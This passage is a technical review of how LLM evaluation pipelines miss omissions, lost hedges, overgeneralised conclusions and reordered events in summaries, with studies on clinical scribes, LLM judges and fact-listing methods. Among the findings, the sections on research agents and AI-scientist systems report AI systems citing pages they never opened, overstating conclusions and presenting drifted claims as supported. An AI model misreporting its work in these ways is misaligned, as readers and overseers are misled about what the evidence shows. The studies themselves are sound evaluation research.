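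Information can also be lost before the model writes anything. An AI scribe that only hears a conversation can't record the label on a medicine box. *One note in three* cites an experiment, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. The scribe with video left out 10 of 2,160 pieces of information.

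### Summaries of longer records

Hospital records are longer than consultations, so a summary has to leave out much more of them. *OmitEHR* looks for information that such a summary should have included but didn't. It first uses a model trained on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences in the record a clinician would include. It then asks an LLM whether the new summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and lists those it doesn't cover. Because the system learns what to include from past summaries, it also learns to ignore anything important that clinicians habitually leave out.

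Lin and colleagues tested the system on 25 hospital summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary. On average, at least one clinician considered 5.64 of the ten clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 2.84. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

These figures cover only part of each record. Nobody searched the rest, which averaged about 580 sentences, so the total number of omissions is unknown. The figures may also be somewhat inflated. The reviewers saw a model-written explanation with each candidate, the test included no decoys to measure how readily they agreed, and a missing fact could be counted twice if it appeared in two sentences. Still, if both clinicians found something important missing from nearly every summary, omission is a routine problem for this summariser.

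Two other hospital studies also found more omissions than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool in regular use. Lin and colleagues counted 46 reported omissions and 5 reported hallucinations in those comments. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

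Clinicians also omit information. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) used simulated primary care records and found that the AI summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. In those cases, reviewers praised the AI for not omitting important information, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission.

Outside medicine, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material included very long documents, science news and legal texts in 24 languages. Raters who didn't know who wrote each summary ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the material. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness,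 while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. The human lead grew with newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training.

The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source, so a lack of space doesn't explain why the models' summaries conveyed less. But a half-point difference in informativeness on a five-point scale can't be converted into a count of missing facts.

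There is less evidence on whether models omit more from long sources, or from particular parts of them. Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than people do. In *OmitEHR*, a sentence's position in the record barely helped predict whether clinicians would include it. Important facts are therefore spread through the whole record, and a summariser that neglects any part will probably lose some. Longer notes did not reduce errors in the audit of the three scribes, where one product's detailed template had about as many errors per note as its short one.

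### A judge with the source in front of it

A judge can't notice an omission without the source, so the obvious remedy is to provide it and ask whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit.

The researchers needed notes with a known omission. Doctors' own notes could not serve as the standard because all 98 that the researchers audited had at least one important discrepancy with the transcript, and the average was 7 or 11, depending on the collection. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had three model critics check the list, and used it to correct the note. They then copied each corrected note and put a single error in the copy, which produced 500 pairs. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in 202. The main test used 495 pairs,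 including 293 of the omission pairs.

The eight judge designs all used the same GPT-family model and differed in three ways. The judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supported the note) or both faithfulness and completeness (whether anything important was missing). It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

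The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is *(W + T/2)/N*, where *N* is the number of pairs, *W* is the number in which the flawed note gets the lower score, and *T* is the number of ties. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge flagged a note when shown it alone, as in real use.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination: added or altered | Discrimination: omission | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
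|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
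| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lower end of the omission range is a slightly unfair measure of the judges, because four of the designs never asked about completeness, and a judge that follows a faithfulness instruction perfectly should score 0.5 on omissions. The four designs that did ask reached only 0.54 to 0.63. When asked once for a score on both criteria, the judge gave the complete and incomplete notes the same score in 63% of pairs.

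Rewording the question barely helped. One judge, already in use in the team's product, had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its instructions. Deleting the line changed its discrimination from 0.518 to 0.505, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. The team also tried an optimiser, a program that has a model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of the gains held up on new consultations.

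These judges had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let the scoring judge reason at length, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of pairs, but discrimination on added and altered content rose too, so omissions remained harder to detect. They were also harder for a Gemini model, which scored above 0.95 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions in the two designs the team repeated. The better of these two designs found about 20% of the incomplete notes while flagging fewer than 4% of the complete ones. The claim that judges can't detect omissions in single notes therefore applies to the GPT-family model under these settings, but not to every judge.

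People may not have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

### Why "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check

If a note contains an invented aspirin allergy, the judge can search the transcript for it, as it can for any other statement in the note. An omitted allergy gives the judge nothing to search for. It must first work out what the note should contain and then check for each item, and the question "is anything missing?" does not supply that list.

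The difficulty also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a very simple form by deleting about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes. Models received the original and the shortened version together and had to list what was missing, which a short computer program can do perfectly.

AbsenceBench tested 14 models on finding deleted text and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6%. Both did well on numbers but badly on code changes, where no model scored above 40%. When the task was to find inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deletions, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. These models date from early 2025, and a current one that can run code could compare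 the two files directly. That comparison doesn't work for a clinical note, because the note is worded differently from the transcript.

Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard for language models to notice because of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model relates one part of a text to another. A deleted line leaves no words for attention to connect to. When they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier for any reader.

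In poems, scores fell as the text got longer, even below 5,000 tokens. Scores were also lower when fewer lines were missing. This is a concern for checking extraction, because a good extractor leaves few gaps. Some of this second effect may come from the F1 measure, since wrongly listing a few lines that are present lowers F1 more when there are few real omissions to find.

### Listing the facts first

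A marker can't help in practice, because whoever placed it would already know where the gap was. The repair that worked for Fox and colleagues was to replace the open question with a series of specific ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades how much the loss of each remaining fact would matter.
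3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact with the grade "critical" is absent.

The optimiser independently produced a prompt based on the same idea. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, in a single call. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had no space to write out the list. Once the judge had space to reason, the prompt became the better of the two detectors.

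| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

The pipeline's fourth step, which applies a rule about critical facts, catches more incomplete notes than the more conventional method of calculating the share of facts that a note covers. With about 38 facts on the list, omitting one changes that share by less than three points, and the average was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for incomplete ones. The team compared the two methods on a smaller set of notes, using the same answers from the judge and the same rate of false alarms. The rule about critical facts identified 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while the share of facts covered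 identified 7.6%.

Adding the list of facts to the prompt of a judge that still gave a single score raised discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate answer for each fact, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, and the separate answers account for the rest.

Decompose-then-verify pipelines lose facts during extraction. This system looks for those lost facts by extracting from the source a second time, without reference to the note, and comparing the results. A fact then escapes notice only if both extractions miss it. This works only if the second extraction is thorough, and there is good evidence that it is. On consultations the team had written themselves, a model that saw only the transcript recovered 646 of the 650 facts the team had listed, excluding 3 of the 30 consultations because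 their lists failed the critics' check.

Real recordings were harder. With the first version of the extraction prompt, 19 of 57 lists still had serious problems after a revision, often because the model had stated garbled speech as definite fact. Changing the prompt, the input and the rules for discarding bad items reduced the number to 4. If a developer used the same model to write the note and list the facts, both might also omit the same facts.

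The pipeline may well have done well because the team built the test in the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. The team responds that a cruder fact-listing judge, with different prompts and a different extraction model, had similar discrimination on the same pairs. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This second piece of evidence is weaker because the physician was a member of the team, which sells evaluation tools.

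### What still gets past the list

Even the better method misses nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. It does worst when the main statement of a fact is gone but a repetition remains elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such pairs, the pipeline's rule flagged none and the single call flagged four, which is about its false-alarm rate. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, as in the Murphy's sign example.

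If a fact is missing from one section but appears elsewhere in the note, the judge can reasonably leave the omission unflagged as long as the next reader will read the whole note. This situation is not rare, since about a third of the facts in the corrected notes appeared more than once. For readers who go straight to one section, the team suggests checking coverage section by section, though they did not test this.

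A long list can instead lead a judge to flag notes that are complete. The cruder fact-listing judge checked about 62 facts per consultation without grading their importance, and it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes because it counted facts they had legitimately left out as omissions.

The figures also changed on 261 real notes from the team's audit, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the rest, while the single call flagged 85.1% of the 87 and 44.2% of the rest. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that did not meet the audit's strict standard. With a new threshold, the single call found 32.2% of the confirmed omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A developer would therefore have to set a new threshold for each kind of text.

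Checking for missing facts doesn't replace checking for false ones. An invented allergy, for example, leaves the share of covered facts unchanged. The pipeline's coverage score had a discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered content, lower than that of any of the eight ordinary judges. The single call, by contrast, scored 0.978.

### Changing the source to see whether the summary depends on it

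*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely. The method doesn't query a judge.

Suppose the source is the passage about the Ostrey Bridge, and the fact to test is that it carries two lanes. One summary is "The two-lane Ostrey Bridge opened in 1932", and another is "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1932". The method works as follows:

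1. A language model reads the source, *X*, and calculates how probable each word of the summary, *S*, would be as its own output. The model doesn't write anything. The average of the log-probabilities is *ℓ(S | X)*.
2. The system replaces "two lanes" with "four lanes" in the source and leaves everything else alone. This gives a changed source, *X′*.
3. The model scores the same summary again, now with the changed source.
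4. The difference is *Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)*. It should be large for the first summary, which now contradicts the source, and close to zero for the second, which doesn't mention lanes.
5. The system repeats this with up to three replacements, such as "six lanes", and averages the differences. The omission score is the negative of that average, so a higher score means that the fact is more likely to be missing.

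The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a chosen fact. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than one with it. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROC values between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that only compared the texts reached 0.640, but the text comparison relied on small models such as DeBERTa and Qwen2.5-14B. A stronger model that looked for the fact in the summary might do much better.

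The control tests show that the score responds to the chosen fact. Using replacements that belonged to other facts lowered AUROC to between 0.533 and 0.553, and deleting unrelated text gave results close to chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so the carefully matched alternatives may be unnecessary.

The score also responds to wording. Karkehabadi and colleagues rephrased the fact in the source without changing its meaning, measured how much this changed the summary's probability, and subtracted the effect. AUROC dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. The subtraction probably removes some of the real signal too, because rephrasing the source makes a summary that repeats its wording less likely, and only a summary that contains the fact can repeat that wording. Even so, much of the method's success seems to depend on shared words, and a summary that states the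 fact in different words would be harder to recognise.

The method also needs access to the model's word probabilities, which not every commercial provider offers. It tests one fact at a time, so someone still has to decide which facts the summary should contain.

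## Distortion: lost hedges, lost conditions and lost links between claims

An extractor can also keep a fact but change its meaning. Fox and colleagues found that judges that have the source detect altered content much more reliably than missing content, but in most pipelines the judge receives only the altered version. Many distortions are also small omissions, in which the extractor drops "may", "in children" or "because" and keeps the rest of the sentence.

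### Which distortions an entailment test detects

The table shows five kinds of distortion and whether each passes the entailment test. The hedged sentence simplifies a radiology example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The financial advice example comes from *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which uses it to show how a summariser might overgeneralise. The example about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, is a real summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, taken from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The other two are invented.

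| Distortion | Source | Extracted claim | Entailment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge becomes a certainty | Lung disease may explain the extra space behind the breastbone | Lung disease explains the extra space behind the breastbone | Fails |
| A condition disappears | Use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific in the third quarter of 2025 | Use of digital advice tools rose 12% | Fails |
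| A quotation becomes an assertion | The inspector said that the bridge was unsafe | The bridge was unsafe | Fails |
| A comparison shifts | Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes | Fails |
| A cause becomes a sequence | The town closed the bridge because the flood had weakened it | The flood weakened the bridge, and the town later closed it | Passes |

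A claim fails the test when the source does not guarantee everything in it, so the test detects the distortion. The last claim passes because it is only weaker than the source.

An extractor can also hide an error by adding a hedge. Suppose a passage states that the flood weakened the pier, but the records show only that it may have. If the extractor adds "may", the passage entails the resulting claim and the records support it, so the writer's overstatement goes undetected.

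Whether a quoted claim would pass without its attribution depends on the verb. "The inspector discovered that the bridge was unsafe" implies that the bridge was unsafe, so that claim would pass on its own.

### When a lost restriction passes the test

A claim that has lost a restriction can pass or fail, depending on the rest of the sentence.

| Source | Claim without the restriction | Entailment test |
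|---|---|---|
| The flood damaged a pier on the eastern side | The flood damaged a pier | Passes |
| The flood damaged every pier on the eastern side | The flood damaged every pier | Fails |
| The flood damaged no pier on the eastern side | The flood damaged no pier | Fails |
| The town will close the bridge if the river rises | The town will close the bridge | Fails |

Dropping "on the eastern side" extends a claim from the eastern piers to all the piers. If the flood damaged at least one eastern pier, it is still true that it damaged at least one pier. But a claim that it damaged every eastern pier, or none of them, may become false when extended, because the western piers may differ.

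The claim that passes can still mislead a judge. If the flood damaged only a western pier, the records support "The flood damaged a pier", even though the passage was wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson designed their test for missing context to find such cases.

Scientific claims are often harder to classify because they don't specify how many cases they cover. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting claims, gives an example about APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. In the original sentence, APOE4 expression "in iPSC-derived neurons" (nerve cells grown from reprogrammed cells) increases a chemical change in the protein tau. The extracted claim omits the cell type. The source entails this claim if it means that APOE4 has the effect in at least some cells, but not if it means that APOE4 has the effect in general.

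Linguists call such unquantified statements generics. *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and two leading LLMs interpret them differently, and suggests that the LLMs may read them more broadly than authors intend. An entailment score for scientific text therefore depends partly on how the evaluator reads generics.

*DecMetrics* (2025) applies the test in reverse, by checking whether the extracted claims, joined together, entail the original text. This can detect a lost causal link or a lost restriction. But it misses a lost hedge, because "weakened" entails "may have weakened". It also penalises an extractor for leaving out an opinion on purpose. A developer would need to test entailment in both directions, and to exclude from the original text whatever the extractor is supposed to drop.

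### How often models change the certainty of a text

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty, without labels showing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the two texts reversed the second time.

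| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, by model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as newspaper copy | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were on the scientific sentences, where GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and on radiology, where Llama lowered it more often.

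Larger models had the problem too. In newspaper rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5%. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, raising certainty in 15.1% and lowering it in about twice as many. When it paraphrased radiology sentences, however, nearly all its changes raised certainty.

People disagree about small differences in certainty, which makes the exact rates unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25 among the 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34).

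When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is a concern for pipelines such as SAFE, which split the text and then rewrite each claim, because a hedge can disappear at either step.

Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of changed sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper rewrites. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which tested a system for drafting scientific papers, asked two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions overstated the evidence, which is unsurprising given the request. With rules against adding unsupported content, 60% to 63% of revisions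 still overstated it.

These rates don't apply directly to claim extraction, because the models had to find new wording, while an extractor can copy most of a sentence. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, only about 1% of the claims from the best extractors failed the entailment test. Summarise-then-judge pipelines are closer to the rewriting tasks. When the five models tested by Belem and colleagues paraphrased, simplified or summarised whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the findings, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases.

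A lost hedge can also affect the judge directly. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that adding hedges to a claim significantly changed a verifier's confidence, while more forceful wording had a weaker effect.

### Summaries that claim more than the study found

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries of scientific papers draw broader conclusions than the papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

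- described a result as true of a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a past result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Two experts coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement).

Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the rates for summaries of those abstracts under three prompts: a plain request, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies.

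| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the model summaries with ones that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. This is an odds ratio, so it does not mean that the model summaries contained such conclusions 4.85 times as often.

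The study's main weakness is that it counts a change of tense alone as an overgeneralisation. One summary changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, and many readers would accept the new wording as an ordinary report of the finding. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of new overgeneralisations equals the number of summaries that moved from past to present tense, for all eight combinations of model and prompt. The headline rates therefore don't show how many summaries lost a patient group, a dose or a time limit.

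There seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. The closest study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Its method extracts a report's main conclusions and collects passages from the cited documents that support or qualify each one. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

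| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

One overstated conclusion was that models based on self-attention need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting. In the cited papers, these models took less computation to train only in particular comparisons, and some were as large as the alternatives or larger.

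A human annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower. The gap between Gemini and the GPT models is probably too large for this to explain.

The agents often had not read what they cited. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. When both models received the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone worked nearly as well.

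Evidence conflicts on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at zero than at their usual setting. The studies measured different things, but developers can't assume that a low temperature prevents distortion.

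### Claim drift in AI-written research

Some AI systems now form a hypothesis, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. Someone who reads only the report is in the same position as a judge that reads only the intermediate text. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in such reports against the records behind them. They audited their own system, XCientist, and three others: EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and AI-Scientist-v2.

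A claim has *drifted* if the system still presents it as supported but it doesn't match the cited source, the code that ran or the experimental results. For example, a system may test a replacement for a model but report the result as if it came from adding something to that model. A claim is *unverifiable* if the records are too incomplete to check it. The totals below combine the published counts for three research tasks.

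| Systems | What the auditors compared | Checks | Drifted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other systems | Cited evidence and the idea based on it | 59 | 6 | 34 |
| | Described method and the code that ran | 114 | 2 | 86 |
| | Experimental results and the conclusion | 171 | 6 | 52 |
| | **Total** | **344** | **14** | **172** |
| XCientist | Cited evidence and the idea based on it | 103 | 1 | 12 |
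| | Described method and the code that ran | 122 | 1 | 7 |
| | Experimental results and the conclusion | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| | **Total** | **362** | **3** | **26** |

Wang and colleagues' main measure, the "audit claim drift rate", counts both confirmed drift and missing records, although a missing record doesn't show that a claim is distorted. The rate for the three systems other than XCientist is 54%, but confirmed drift accounts for only 4 percentage points of that. Among the checks they could decide, the auditors found drift in 14 of 172 (8%) for those three systems and 3 of 336 (1%) for XCientist. XCientist also had an advantage because its developers designed it to keep the records this kind of audit needs.

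### True claims that add up to a false story

The distortions described so far each change a single claim. A text can also be false even when every claim extracted from it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

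The benchmark has 1,303 items based on summaries of books and television episodes. For each item, GPT-4o-mini split a correct summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story in which each event followed the one before. The stories had four levels of difficulty, and the hardest had only 5% to 15% of the event pairs in the wrong order. People checked 200 stories and found that at least 96% had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

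Each method scored the correct and false stories against the original book text or episode transcript. The results are AUROC percentages, where guessing gives 50.

| Method | What it judges | All levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentences | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 55.9 | 55.7 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 | 56.3 |
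| GPT-4o-mini | The whole story | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore | Facts and their order | 65.3 | 57.9 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as one would expect when the individual facts are true. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 64.2 when it read the whole story, which is almost 14 points higher but still poor. A 2026 model would probably do better with the whole story, but a better judge wouldn't help FActScore, because the list of facts doesn't contain the error.

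DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds. A model then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the evidence and once according to the story. The score is

*α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D*

where *S_E* and *S_D* are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and *α* is the share of all facts that are events. *S_O* is 1 minus the share of event pairs whose order differs. A story with four true events and no descriptive facts has six pairs. If three pairs are in the wrong order, DoveScore gives 0.5, while FActScore would give 1.

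DoveScore can't rely on the order in which a text mentions events, because writers often tell them out of order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used passages with 80,406 pairs of events in which one happened before the other, and the text mentioned the later event first in 23.9% of them.

### Can a list of claims represent a text?

MontageLie supports a general argument against judging claims independently:

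1. A claim-by-claim pipeline judges each claim alone and calculates its score only from those judgements.
2. Two texts can yield the same claims but differ in order, cause or contrast.
3. This difference can make one text true and the other false.
4. The pipeline must then give both texts the same score, however good its judge is.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly objects that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot express order or grouping, and that checking event order only partly fixes this.

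The third premise is weakest when the lost link is a contrast. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) splits "Ozempic helped me lose weight, but it made me constantly nauseous" into one claim about the benefit and one about the side effect. Dropping "but" removes the speaker's contrast without making either claim less true. Losing a link of cause or order can change whether the text is true.

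The main reply to the second premise is that "The violence happened before the outing" is itself a claim, and if the extractor includes it, the two stories no longer yield the same list. *CREDENCE* gives an example with two versions of the APOE4 sentence, one in which the gene variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons and one in which it causes that degeneration. The judge accepted both sentences when it read them whole, but when it received the causal link as a separate claim, it accepted "delays" and rejected "causes". A separate claim can therefore let a judge distinguish two such texts, but the example doesn't show that the judge chose correctly. *CREDENCE* counts both verdicts as right, although laboratory work on such neurons has linked APOE4 to more of this degeneration.

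*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also requires its extractor to identify relations such as cause, time, comparison and attribution before it splits a sentence. The method improves on earlier ones overall, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of this step. *LOOMSUM* (2026) prompts the model to extract "linked claims", which can span several sentences, and to keep the stated strength of any causal relation.

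Twenty events form 190 pairs, but the extraction step doesn't need to list a link for every pair, because some links follow from others. If A came before B and B came before C, then A came before C. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an average of 88.7% of a passage's time relations followed from two others in this way.

Unstated links between claims are harder to extract. A MontageLie story can suggest a cause by putting one event after another. An extractor that includes only what the text states will miss this link. If it may infer causes, it can also add some that the writer never intended.

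### Testing the reply with TriQua

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) presents the most detailed version of the reply. Its extractor writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds *qualifiers* where needed. From a sentence about France's population, it extracts "France – has population of – 64.5 million", with separate qualifiers for the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. A judge reads the fact with its qualifiers and marks any part that is wrong. Each core fact and each qualifier counts as one unit in the score, so a wrong year doesn't make the population figure count as wrong too.

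TriQua's instructions cover all five kinds of distortion:

- **Hedges:** words such as "can" and "may" stay in the relation.
- **Conditions:** time, place and other limits become qualifiers.
- **Quotations:** the act of saying something becomes the main fact, and the statement becomes its object.
- **Comparisons:** if a sentence says "higher" or "more", the extractor looks for the missing point of comparison in the context and adds it.
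- **Causes and sequences:** these become qualifiers such as "reason" or "after".

For long answers about many subjects, two judge models rated 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the source, compared with 97.0% and 95.7% of VeriScore's claims. TriQua therefore seems to add less unsupported content, but the entailment test doesn't measure how many links between claims were lost.

HoVer is a harder test, a dataset of claims that a judge can check only by combining several facts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger used it to compare TriQua with VeriScore, which keeps each claim as an ordinary sentence, and with a judge that read the whole original claim. The scores are F1, in percent.

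| Model | Whole claim | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 85.2 | 83.4 | 79.6 |

TriQua came last with both models, although it outperformed VeriScore on most of the other material in the same experiment. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger suggest that sentences are slightly better at preserving the connections needed for this kind of reasoning.

One likely reason is that a qualifier can modify only the core fact, not another qualifier. Consider "The town closed the bridge because the inspector said that the flood may have weakened the pier". The reason for the closure contains a reported statement, which contains a hedge. TriQua can put the whole reason into one qualifier, but the judge then has to check several claims at once, which splitting was supposed to avoid. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested both biographies and long answers. The extractor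 mistakenly attached a qualifier to another qualifier more often on the long answers, which contain more complex sentences. Errors in using qualifiers were still rare, at about 2% or less.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger did not test TriQua on MontageLie. It would probably perform poorly, because its instructions prohibit the extractor from adding anything that the text only implies. If a false story contains no words such as "after" or "because", TriQua has no stated link to extract and would produce much the same facts as from the true story.

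## Invention: content the source never contained

An extractor that infers unstated links can also write claims that have no basis in the source. Such a claim is an *invention* even if it is true, because the pipeline is supposed to check the claims in the source.

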